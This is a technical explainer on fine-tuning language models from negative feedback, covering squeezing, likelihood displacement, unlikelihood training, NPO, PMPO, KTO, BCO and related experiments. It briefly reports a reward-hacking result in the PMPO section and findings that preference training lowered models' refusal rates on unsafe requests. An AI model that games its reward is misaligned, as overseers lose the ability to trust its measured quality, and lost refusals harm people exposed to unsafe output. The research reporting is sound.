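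Training on a good answer to the same prompt should help too. If the developer raises B and lowers C in the same step, the terms that favoured A cancel. B's logit rises by 1, C's falls by 1 and A's doesn't change, which gives probabilities of 0.501 for A, 0.486 for B and 0.013 for C. Ren's later thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), confirms that squeezing cancels in a single paired update like this. It explains that squeezing still appears in DPO because the two responses share the same context only at their first token. After that the contexts differ, so the cancellation weakens and the effect can build up over the rest of the text. A single thumbs-down provides no answer B to raise, so it lacks even this partial protection.

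*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the effect to errors that grow quickly under negative updates in the directions where the loss curves most steeply. It proposes using an existing training method that avoids regions of sharp curvature.

### When the probability goes to the opposite answer

Squeezing explains why the most probable response gains probability, but sometimes the gains go to a response that means the opposite of the one the developer wanted. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied likelihood displacement, their term for a fall in the probability of preferred responses while the training loss improves. In their smallest experiment, they used DPO to train a model on one prompt with two one-word answers, choosing themselves which answer to label as preferred. Training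 the one-billion-parameter OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 on average at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

The cause lies in how the model represents words. Its last layer holds a vector $W$ for each token, and the more closely the model's internal state lines up with a token's vector, the higher that token's logit. In Razin and colleagues' simplified analysis, the log-probability of any third token $z$ changes in proportion to

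$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}\rangle$$

plus an amount that is the same for every such token. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the preferred and rejected tokens. "No" and "Never" have much in common, so subtracting one from the other removes most of the shared meaning. What remains can point towards "Yes".

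The same thing happened with full responses. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chatbots refuse unsafe requests more often. For each request, they sampled two answers from the model. An automatic judge identified refusals, which were preferred to other answers, and a reward model broke ties. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so the training mostly taught the model to prefer one refusal to another. The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Training only on the 5% of pairs whose two answers had the least similar internal representations prevented the drop. Adding ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answer also prevented it, but raised the refusal rate less.

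These figures come from ranked pairs labelled by software, so they can't be applied directly to thumbs-downs. But the danger is clear for a developer whose users dislike being refused. If users downvote a curt refusal to help with something dangerous, lowering its probability could make either a politer refusal or compliance more likely, and the downvote provides no information about which of the two should replace it.

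### Why punishment without a limit destroys fluency

Ordinary fine-tuning slows down as a text becomes nearly certain, because its logit then barely moves. Training against a text speeds up as it becomes less likely, because the push on its logit is $1-p_c$, which grows as the text's probability $p_c$ falls. There is also no lower limit on $\log p_c$. Users would hardly notice a drop in probability from 0.01 to 0.0001, but it improves the objective as much as a drop from 1 to 0.01.

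A training program that keeps lowering the probability of every token in the faulty database command, including the harmless `DELETE FROM users`, will eventually damage the model's ability to write database commands at all. The harm can spread to other prompts, since the same parameters produce every answer. Squeezing leads to repetition when the punished tokens were already unlikely, but when they were likely, their probability can shift to unrelated tokens. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, saw this second effect when they trained Qwen3-8B-Base only against its own wrong answers and it ended up producing garbled characters.

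### Ways to limit the penalty

Welleck and colleagues introduced unlikelihood training in 2019 to stop models from repeating themselves. Their negative examples were repeated words and phrases, which a program can find without human feedback. The loss is $-\log(1-p_c)$, and it lowers the logit of the bad token by $\eta p_c$, whereas plain reversal lowers it by $\eta(1-p_c)$. For response C, the push is 0.05 instead of 0.95, and it shrinks as C becomes less likely. After one step, the probabilities are 0.707 for A, 0.247 for B and 0.046 for C. This is a much smaller change than plain reversal makes, but it still slightly lowers the probability of B, because the loss contains no preference between A and B.

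The CRINGE loss, from Adolphs and colleagues, chooses a beneficiary. For each token $c$ in a bad text, the training program samples an alternative $a$ from the handful of other tokens that the model considers most likely, and minimises

$$-\log\frac{e^{z_a}}{e^{z_a}+e^{z_c}}$$

CRINGE changes only the logits of these two tokens. If the alternative to C is B, one step of size 1 gives A 0.675, B 0.285 and C 0.041, which raises B's probability. The loss flattens out once the alternative's logit is far above the bad token's. The method's weakness is that it assumes the alternative is better. If the alternative after `DELETE FROM users` is another wrong condition, CRINGE will make that error more likely.

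Negative preference optimization (NPO) measures progress against the reference model. Zhang, Lin, Bai and Mei proposed it in 2024 for unlearning, which means making a model forget particular texts that it saw in training. The negative examples were thus texts selected for removal, and people hadn't necessarily judged them to be bad. NPO is DPO without the winning response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

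Its gradient is the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta$ multiplied by a weight

$$w = \frac{2\rho^\beta}{1+\rho^\beta}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

At the start, $\rho$ and $w$ are both 1, so the first step is the same as plain reversal. When the text has become a hundred times less probable, $w$ is 0.02 at $\beta = 1$ but still 0.77 at $\beta = 0.1$, so a developer who sets $\beta$ very low loses most of the protection. NPO limits how long training pushes against the bad text, but it doesn't determine where the removed probability goes, and its first few steps cause the same squeezing as plain reversal. KTO, a method for separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down examples, also compares the policy with a reference model.

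### PMPO and the need for a KL term

Researchers at Google DeepMind developed a method that protects the other responses explicitly. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, call it preference-based maximum a posteriori policy optimization, or PMPO. Training maximises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D_a}[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)] - (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D_r}[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta]$$

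$D_a$ holds accepted responses and $D_r$ holds rejected ones, and the two sets need not share any prompts. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. When $\alpha = 0$, the first term is zero and the model learns only from rejected responses.

The KL term comes out of the derivation. Abdolmaleki and colleagues start with an ideal policy, which is the reference model with each response reweighted by its chance of being good:

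$$q(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\big(1 - P(\text{bad}\mid y,x)\big)$$

Imitating $q$ means raising the average of $\log\pi_\theta$ over $q$'s responses. Multiplying out the bracket splits this average into two parts. The first is an average over everything the reference model would write, which is the KL term apart from a constant. The second subtracts the bad responses. A developer who trains only against bad responses leaves out the KL term, which keeps the probabilities of other responses close to the reference model's.

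This KL term runs in the opposite direction from the usual penalty, which averages over the policy's own responses. In the A, B, C example, if the policy put all its probability on A, the usual penalty would be only $\log(1/0.70)$, or 0.36. PMPO's would be infinite, because the reference model would still sometimes produce B and the policy never would.

The logits show how large $\beta$ must be. At $\alpha = 0$, the combined push on a response that nobody rejected is proportional to

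$$(1-\beta)\,p_i + \beta\,p_i^{\text{ref}}$$

When $\beta$ is below 1, responses that have grown more probable get a larger push, so squeezing reinforces itself. When $\beta$ is above 1, they get a smaller push. This agrees with Abdolmaleki and colleagues, who report that learning from rejected text is stable only when $\beta$ exceeds $1-\alpha$. This threshold is only a minimum, and keeping the remaining responses in their original proportion can require a much larger $\beta$. If training continues indefinitely in the three-response example, $\beta = 2$ leaves A with 95% and B with 5%, while $\beta = 20$ leaves them with 74% and 26%, which is their original proportion with C removed. The derivation gives the right $\beta$ as one divided by the share of the reference model's responses that are bad, which works out to 20 in this example.

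Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested PMPO on Gemma 2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. They took 500,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations and sampled four responses to each from the model. A reward model trained on ranked human preferences, not users, scored the responses, and the training program accepted the top two and rejected the bottom two. The reward model scored fresh samples at every step, so the data were on-policy and every response had a label. Because half of the responses were always rejected, the derived weight is 2, which the researchers used for negative-only training.

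Under these favourable conditions, training on rejected responses alone raised the model's reward as long as $\beta$ was high enough. Training on both kinds of response raised it faster but also led to reward hacking soonest. The reward kept rising while the trained model's win rate against the original, as judged by GPT-4, started to drop.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested training on negative examples using recordings of a robot's 140,000 attempts to stack objects. Many of the attempts were bad. The researchers used a value function, a model that estimates how much reward will follow from an action, to label each action in the first 40,000 attempts as accepted or rejected. They then compared several ways to train a new policy.

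| Training signal | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation of all recordings | 24 |
| Imitation plus accepted actions | 26 |
| Accepted actions only | 27 |
| Imitation plus rejected actions | 77 |
| Imitation plus accepted and rejected actions | 93 |

Imitation alone copied the bad attempts along with the good ones, and lowering the probability of the rejected actions undid much of this copying. Abdolmaleki and colleagues say that they built the dataset to make the effect strong and that the effect may be weaker in more natural settings. A chatbot developer would need downvotes that cover much of the error in the reference model's output. When users downvote only a small fraction of bad answers, as they did with BlenderBot 3, the KL term preserves most of the errors.

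### Learning wrong answers in order to reject them

A separate model can be trained on the bad text so that the main model never trains on it. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) built such a system, called Likra, for multiple-choice tests. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on correct answers and another on wrong ones, both with the ordinary loss, which raises the probability of the training text. To answer a question, Likra scores each option by its log-probability under the first copy minus its log-probability under the second. Neither copy is trained to lower the probability of any text, so the squeezing effect does not arise.

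The wrong answers came from the tests' own answer keys. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Mistral-7B scored 60.0% before training, 66.3% after fine-tuning on correct answers and 81.2% as Likra. Most of the gain came from increasing the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128, which added nearly 15 percentage points, while doubling the number of correct answers typically added less than one. Likra worked about as well when the first copy was the original model, without any training on correct answers.

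A few hundred wrong answers are too few to teach a model much science, so Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already knew most of the correct answers and that the wrong ones taught it to separate them from plausible alternatives. Some of the gain could also have come from the second copy learning what wrong options look like in a particular test, whatever the question. This is a real concern for HellaSwag, the other benchmark, where a language model wrote the wrong options and Likra's score rose to 96.3%. Users' downvotes don't come from a test-setter with a recognisable style, so the gain may not carry over to them.

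Likra learned the most from plausible errors. Wrong options from the same question worked better than answers to other science questions, which worked better than sentences from an unrelated test, though even the unrelated sentences brought Likra to about 70%. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) builds on this finding by training a separate model to produce wrong solutions with convincing reasoning, for use as negative examples. For a developer with many downvoted responses, a subtly wrong answer is probably more useful than obvious nonsense, but users are most likely to miss this kind of error.

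Likra can't easily write a chatbot's answers because it only compares finished ones. Hamdan and Yuret suggest using it to check answers for accuracy instead.

### Reinforcement learning from wrong answers alone

Mathematics problems suit negative-only training best because a program can check each final answer. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 such problems. The model made eight attempts at each problem, and the checker marked every attempt right or wrong. One version of the training updated the model only on correct attempts, and another only on wrong ones. The table gives the percentage of test problems that each version solved in one attempt and at least once in 256 attempts. MATH is a large set of competition problems, and AIME 2025 is a much harder contest with 30 problems.

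| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct attempts only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, by a standard method (PPO) | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, correct attempts at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Negative-only training, which never rewards a correct solution, nearly matched PPO on a single attempt at MATH. It also did very well over 256 attempts because it kept the variety that positive-only training lost. The AIME differences are less certain, since 53.3% against 46.7% is a difference of two problems.

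The softmax calculation explains why this didn't make the model collapse. The wrong attempts were the model's own, so they were often fairly probable, and penalizing probable text spreads probability over the alternatives. In Zhu and colleagues' analysis, the push on a token is also proportional to its probability, so penalizing rare tokens has little effect. Once the model stops making an error, the error no longer appears in its attempts and is no longer penalized. Probability could also shift to correct answers, since the model could already solve 63% of the MATH problems on a single attempt.

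Tang and colleagues, who also used a checker for the labels, found that the result holds only for some models. Negative-only training improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, though less than training on both kinds of attempt. It harmed DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model already fine-tuned to reason at length, and did not steadily improve Qwen3-8B-Base, the model that produced garbled text. They also changed the weight on individual tokens and saw the pattern the softmax formula predicts. Punishing likely tokens more strongly made the model's choices more varied, and punishing unlikely tokens more strongly made them less varied. The setting that worked best on validation problems gave wrong attempts twice the weight of correct ones.

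*EAPO* (2026) extended the comparison to open-ended questions with Qwen3-8B, again using rewards calculated during training rather than user votes. Negative-only training kept the output varied, and its rewards rose faster than those of positive-only training. It also produced longer responses, as it had for Tang and colleagues, because it discourages errors without encouraging brevity. This might be a problem for chatbots, since verbosity was the most common type of failure in Hong and colleagues' logs.

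*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the positive and negative parts of DPO and found that the positive part contributed more on text similar to the training data. The negative part mattered later in training and on unfamiliar text, where it may help DPO generalise better than ordinary fine-tuning on good answers.

### Why a checked error is a cleaner signal than a downvote

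A checker applies the same standard to every answer, including those that users wouldn't have voted on, so its acceptance of an answer is much more informative than the absence of a vote. It also marks the current model's answers immediately, while votes may be on answers from a model that the developer has since replaced.

Downvotes also differ from a mathematics checker in the errors they contain. The checker can accept a solution that reached the right number by bad reasoning, but it seldom rejects a correct one. With BlenderBot 3, crowdworkers considered about half of the downvoted messages good. Training against a thousand such messages would penalise nearly 500 acceptable ones, and the removed probability would go to outputs that were already likely. Training on upvotes as well could restore some of the probability removed by mistake, which negative-only training can't do.

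Even a reliable label applies to the whole answer, and a wrong answer can contain a lot of good material. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) fine-tuned the model Qwen2.5-14B-Base to imitate long solutions whose final answers were wrong, and it outperformed the standard instruction-tuned version by 31.67% on the 2024 AIME contest. Imitating solutions with correct final answers worked better, by 5 to 10% across the benchmarks. The wrong solutions included useful habits, such as checking earlier steps and trying another approach, and a penalty on every token would discourage those habits along with the errors.

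Lowering the probability of a bad answer is also less likely to produce a good one in conversation than in mathematics. If a mathematics model stops giving one wrong number, its next most likely answer has a fair chance of being correct, but a chatbot that stops giving one piece of bad relationship advice may repeat the same advice in other words. A developer who trains against downvotes should therefore sample new answers to the same prompts and have someone judge them, because a fall in the old answer's probability shows only that training optimized the loss, not that the new answers are better.

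### Can punished text come back?

Lowering the probability of a text doesn't necessarily remove it from the model. To make a particular password unlikely, for example, a model has to store some information about that password. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, tested in 2023 whether a model could later use such information to write text that appeared in its training only as a punished example.

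The texts were artificial passwords, each a sequence of 16 tokens drawn from a set of 26. Roger fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters, on one group of random passwords. He then used DPO to make 2,560 other passwords less likely than random ones after the prefix "regular". In the last phase, he continued this training while also teaching the model to write 95% of the punished passwords after the prefix "reverse". The remaining 5%, or 128 passwords, never appeared as text to imitate, and Roger tested whether "reverse" would make them more likely too. He had assigned all the labels, so no human judgment was involved.

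The trained model gave the correct tokens of the held-out passwords an average probability of about 4.3%, which is 13% higher than the 3.8% (1 in 26) expected by chance. The increase was consistent over eight runs, with a p-value below 0.0003, and did not appear for the random passwords from the first phase, which Roger had never punished. Over all 16 tokens, it makes a typical held-out password about seven times as likely as chance. Chance is about one in $4 \times 10^{22}$, so nobody could have obtained a password by asking for it.

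Even this effect depended on favourable conditions. The model saw each punished password 60 times, Roger froze the first half of the network, and the effect vanished without the prefixes. It also disappeared when he held out 25% or more of the punished passwords. He tested Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and found the effect in only some of them. These results don't establish how a model hundreds of times larger would behave. Larger models memorise text after fewer repetitions and generalise better from instructions, which could strengthen the effect. But developers don't normally train a model to reproduce most of the text they have punished.

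The risk is probably small for ordinary thumbs-downs, because the model wrote the bad answer itself and the penalty teaches it little new text. But when a downvoted answer quotes a customer's address from the conversation, or when the negative examples are forum posts containing private information, the model may see that information for the first time in the examples meant to suppress it. Someone who can read the model's token probabilities might then look for it by searching for suspiciously unlikely strings. Roger advises developers to limit sensitive information in training data, even when it appears only with the lowest possible reward, unless they can show that the effect is very unlikely to occur in their model.

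## Training on separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down examples

A developer with both upvotes and downvotes can raise the probability of some responses and lower that of others, but the good and bad responses usually answer different prompts. DPO can't use such unpaired data, but PMPO and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) can. KTO is the best-known method designed for unpaired data, and Ethayarajh and colleagues based it on a psychological theory of how people judge gains and losses. It compares each response with an estimate of how far the policy as a whole has moved, which takes the place of the missing second response.

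### How KTO scores a single response

KTO starts from the implied reward, which also appears in DPO's loss. It is the response's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log\pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Every response starts with an implied reward of 0. If training makes the faulty database command 20 times less likely, its implied reward falls to $\log(1/20)$, or about −3. Computing this reward requires no reward model. For the best policy, $\beta r_\theta$ differs from the true reward only by $\beta\log Z(x)$, the term that cancels in DPO.

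The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is also the average implied reward of the responses that the policy would now write. If training raises the probability of an upvoted answer by making the model more enthusiastic about everything, the answer's implied reward rises, but so does $z_0$, and the answer gains little relative to it. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that this forces the model to learn exactly what made the answer good, which is a loose description because the training program treats $z_0$ as a constant when it computes each update. The reference point affects how strongly an example counts, but not whether training pushes that example's probability up or down.

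Computing $z_0$ properly would require constantly sampling new responses, which is slow. The training program instead reuses the current batch, the small group of examples that it processes together. It matches each prompt with the response to the next prompt, so a request for a recipe might go with the database command. It then averages the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with zero. For example, implied rewards of −1, 2 and 5 give an estimate of 2, while −4, −1 and 2 average −1 and give an estimate of 0. Correctly matched pairs would give a worse estimate because people often chose those responses for being unusually good or bad, which makes their implied rewards extreme. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the mismatched estimate is biased, but it takes little compute.

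A value function then converts the distance from the reference point into a score:

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is a good example}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is a bad example}\end{cases}$$

KTO's loss is the average of $\lambda_y - v(x,y)$, where $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ for good ("desirable") examples and $\lambda_U$ for bad ("undesirable") ones. With both weights at 1, $\beta = 0.1$ and $z_0 = 0$, the loss on a bad example starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.27 at an implied reward of −10 and 0.007 at −50. Because the loss can't fall below zero, there is little to gain from pushing a bad response down forever, whereas plain reversed fine-tuning keeps pushing. This limits the squeezing effect, but each update on a bad example still has the same direction as in plain reversal,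 and KTO doesn't control where the removed probability goes.

KTO's value function comes from prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed from experiments with monetary gambles. In their 1992 version, the typical person feels a loss 2.25 times as strongly as an equal gain. The original curve's exponent made training unstable, so Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the curve with the logistic function. They also set the weights on thumbs-up and thumbs-down examples to 1 by default, so standard KTO has no loss aversion.

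### Weighting unequal numbers of good and bad examples

Vote data rarely contains equal numbers of upvotes and downvotes. With $n_D$ good and $n_U$ bad examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend weights that satisfy

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \le \frac{3}{2}$$

If there are ten bad examples for every good one and each bad example has a weight of 1, each good example should have a weight between 10 and 15. For the paper-review tool, with its 407 upvotes and 283 downvotes, the weight on good examples would need to be between about 0.7 and 1.04.

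The range comes from trial and error. On unbalanced samples from three datasets of human preferences, a total weight of 4 to 3 in favour of good examples worked best, whichever kind was scarcer. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored by GPT-4, equal total weights worked best. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that good examples deserve slightly more weight because most benchmarks reward good answers more than the avoidance of bad ones, and that developers may want to give bad examples more weight for a task such as preventing toxic output.

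*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) explains KTO differently. It argues that a negative label carries more information than a positive one because it rules out a region of possible responses, and that KTO's asymmetric weights reflect this. But KTO's default weights are equal, and the recommended ones give good examples more weight. The argument also depends on the label being right, which was doubtful for about half of BlenderBot 3's downvotes.

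Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, adapted KTO to a model that writes by filling in masked words in parallel. They removed increasing shares of the good or the bad examples, adjusting the weights so that the two groups still had equal total weight. Removing good examples hurt the model much more than removing bad ones.

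The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ can correct for the number of votes of each kind but not for who casts them. In the earlier example of two answering styles, the worse style received more upvotes and fewer downvotes because of who chose to vote. No choice of weights would put the better style ahead, because each weight applies equally to both styles.

### Why some examples stop counting

KTO pushes on a response with a strength proportional to $s(1-s)$, where $s = \sigma(\beta(r_\theta - z_0))$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $z_0 = 0$, this factor takes the following values for a downvoted response.

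| Implied reward | −50 | −20 | 0 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s(1-s)$ | 0.007 | 0.105 | 0.25 | 0.105 | 0.007 |

An implied reward of 50 is plausible because token probabilities multiply over a whole response. A 200-token answer reaches it if each token's probability rises by an average of only 28%.

At an implied reward of −50, the policy already avoids the downvoted response, so a weak update is sensible. At +50, the policy has become far more likely than the reference model to write it, but the update is equally weak. Either the label is wrong, perhaps because a user downvoted a correct answer they didn't like, or the label is right and the example is hard to learn. KTO can't distinguish the two cases and gives both almost no weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues present this as protection against noisy feedback, but acknowledge that it can also make the model miss difficult things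 it needs to learn. They recommend a lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data to reduce that risk. At $\beta = 0.01$, the factor at an implied reward of 50 is 0.235, so the example counts almost fully, whether its label is right or wrong.

This protection is absent at first because every implied reward starts at 0, so a mistaken downvote begins with the full factor of 0.25. The factor shrinks only if other examples move the policy in the opposite direction. That could happen for a stray downvote on a kind of answer that most voters like, but not for a mistake that many users share, such as downvoting every refusal, because there will be few upvotes on refusals to outweigh it.

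Contradictory labels raise a related problem. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B and 40% prefer B. DPO's best policy multiplies the odds of A against B by $(0.6/0.4)^{1/\beta}$, which is about 58 at $\beta = 0.1$. If the reference model favoured B by more than 58 to 1, the trained model will still favour B, against the majority. With a majority of only 51%, this happens if the reference model favoured B by more than about 1.5 to 1. KTO with equal weights always pushes the odds towards the majority's answer. The current version of the KTO paper, which revised the theory, proves only that each update pushes in this direction, not that A will end up more likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues also note that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

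### How KTO compares with DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues first trained models on three datasets of ranked pairs: Anthropic-HH, OpenAssistant and SHP, which contains pairs of Reddit comments ranked by score. They split up each pair and labeled the higher-ranked answer good and the other bad, so $n$ pairs became $2n$ separate examples. They then used GPT-4 to compare the trained models' answers with answers from the datasets.

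After ordinary fine-tuning, KTO was about as good as DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. Without that fine-tuning, KTO beat DPO on the Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, though the difference was statistically significant only at 7 and 30 billion. The two methods did not differ significantly on the Pythia models. DPO without fine-tuning also made the models ramble and invent whole conversations, while KTO kept their answers about the same length.

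KTO might have benefited from the pairing, since each bad example still had a better answer to the same prompt in the data. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested this by discarding up to 90% of the good examples when training Llama-7B, which left one good example for every ten bad ones. They gave bad examples a weight of 1 and good examples a weight of 13.33. The model still outperformed one trained with DPO on all the pairs.

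They also used KTO to train Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant with only one response per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. GPT-4 preferred this model's answers to the dataset's in 63.1% of comparisons, against 65.2% for KTO on all the responses and 60.0% for DPO. The margins of error are nearly four points, so these results are better evidence that KTO works without pairs than that it beats DPO. The difference between DPO and KTO on all the responses was larger, and significant, when humans judged the answers. In 214 comparisons for each model, they preferred KTO's answers to the dataset's 72.9% of the time and DPO's 62.1%.

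The largest gains came from training a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4's scores determined the winning and losing responses. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, which contains difficult reasoning tasks. It includes several versions of KTO in which Ethayarajh and colleagues changed one part of the method.

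| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO, reference point fixed at 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO, no reference model, good weight 1.75 | 47.5 | 51.6 |
| KTO, good weight 0.5 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO, good weight 2 | 43.0 | 45.3 |
| KTO, logarithm of the logistic function | 42.5 | 43.2 |
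| KTO, straight line instead of a curve | 42.0 | 6.1 |

The straight-line version never reduces its push on an example, however far the policy has moved, and its performance collapses on BIG-Bench Hard, as one would expect when the penalty has no limit. Taking the logarithm of the logistic function, as DPO does, keeps the push strong on hard examples and loses nearly all of KTO's advantage on GSM8K. Developers with unbalanced votes have reason to choose their weights carefully, since setting the weight on good examples to 0.5 lowered the score on one benchmark by 22 points.

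KTO's advantage over DPO varied a lot by task. The two scored within a point of each other on general knowledge and programming, but on TydiQA, a test of question answering in several languages, KTO scored 31.2 to DPO's 36.5.

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when the feedback is binary, especially if one kind of label is scarce. For ranked preference data, they expect DPO to work better if the labels contain little noise and few contradictions, because KTO may then underfit. They think KTO usually matched or beat DPO in their experiments because public preference datasets combine the judgments of many people who disagree.

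### When the bad examples are only losing answers

The "bad" responses in these experiments had only lost a comparison, so some may have been good answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues call their way of splitting pairs naive and expect a more careful one to work better.

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, asked language models to rate the winning and losing responses from 5,000 ranked pairs, one response at a time. Some of the models gave the losing responses an average of 7 to 8 out of 10, only slightly below the winning ones. These models tended to give high and inconsistent scores, so these ratings don't prove that the losing responses were good.

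Jindal and colleagues had an automatic judge compare the rejected responses in one KTO dataset with answers from LLaDA-8B-Instruct, the model they were about to train. The rejected responses won 47.3% of the time, with ties split equally, so the "bad" examples were almost as good as the model's own answers. On UltraFeedback, the rejected responses won 40.0% of the time. Jindal and colleagues still improved the model on both datasets, which suggests that KTO can learn from the difference between better and worse answers even when the worse ones are acceptable.

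It is hard to predict whether KTO would do better or worse with real votes. A justified downvote means that somebody found an answer unsatisfactory, not just worse than another. But votes contain more mistakes of other kinds, and upvoted and downvoted answers may come from different kinds of prompts. When a developer splits ranked pairs, every prompt appears once with a good response and once with a bad one. Even when Ethayarajh and colleagues kept one response per prompt, the good and bad examples came from the same pool of prompts. If real upvotes cluster in friendly conversations and downvotes in database questions, a model trained on them could reduce its loss by becoming less likely to write anything that looks like a database answer.

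### Correcting for different prompts

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, addressed this problem directly. Binary Classifier Optimization, or BCO, treats the policy as a classifier that has to tell upvoted responses from downvoted ones. Its score for a response is $u = \beta r_\theta(x,y)$, and the loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{up}}\big[\log\sigma(u - \delta)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{down}}\big[\log\sigma(\delta - u)\big]$$

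where $\delta$ is a threshold. To connect this with DPO, take a good response with score $u_w$ and a bad one with score $u_l$, and let $a = u_w - \delta$ and $b = \delta - u_l$. DPO's loss is $\log(1+e^{-(a+b)})$, while BCO's is the logarithm of

$$(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{-b}) = 1 + e^{-a} + e^{-b} + e^{-(a+b)}$$

BCO's loss is always larger than DPO's, so a low BCO loss guarantees a low DPO loss. The sum of the two extra terms is smallest when the threshold $\delta$ is halfway between the scores. For scores of 3 and 1, DPO's loss is 0.13, while BCO's is 1.36 with a threshold of 0 and 0.63 with a threshold of 2. With unpaired data, the training program sets $\delta$ to the midpoint between the average scores of the upvoted and downvoted responses.

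This guarantee applies to pairs of responses to the same prompt. Unpaired votes satisfy it on average only if upvoted and downvoted prompts come from the same distribution. When they don't, the first version of the paper multiplies each downvoted example's term in the loss by

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{up})}{p(x \mid \text{down})} = \frac{P(\text{up} \mid x)}{P(\text{down} \mid x)} \times \frac{n_{\text{down}}}{n_{\text{up}}}$$

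Suppose 80% of upvoted prompts ask for creative writing and 20% for database commands, and the shares are reversed among downvoted prompts. Each downvote on creative writing then gets a weight of 4, and each downvote on a database command gets 0.25. The weighted downvotes are 80% creative writing, the same as the upvotes, so the model can no longer tell upvotes from downvotes by subject alone.

Nobody knows these shares for free-form prompts, so Jung and colleagues estimated them. They converted each prompt into a list of numbers with a small text-embedding model, then trained a simple classifier on those numbers to predict whether the prompt came with an upvote. If the classifier gives a prompt an 80% chance of an upvote, the first fraction is 4. The second fraction is 1 because they assumed equal numbers of upvotes and downvotes, but a developer with unequal numbers needs to include the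 second fraction.

Jung and colleagues tested the correction on simulated votes. They took UltraFeedback's responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo, one per prompt, and counted a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. Factual questions received far fewer thumbs-up than ordinary chat, so the thumbs-up and thumbs-down examples had different mixes of prompts. They then trained the 1.6-billion-parameter StableLM-2 and had a judge compare its answers with GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

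| Training | Win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|
| Classifier loss with a threshold of 0 | 12.18% |
| With the adjusted threshold | 13.75% |
| With the prompt correction | 14.84% |
| With both | 16.16% |

The gains in the table are small, but the correction improved the results for both models tested, with responses from each of three chatbots. KTO failed to improve StableLM-2 in two of these three simulations. The correction may also have a serious drawback with real votes. If users almost never upvote the chatbot's database answers because most of them are faulty, downvotes on those answers will get weights close to zero, and the correction would remove the downvotes from the subject where they would be most useful. Jung and colleagues tried weighting the upvotes instead, which avoids this problem, but that method did best in one simulation and worse than no correction in another.

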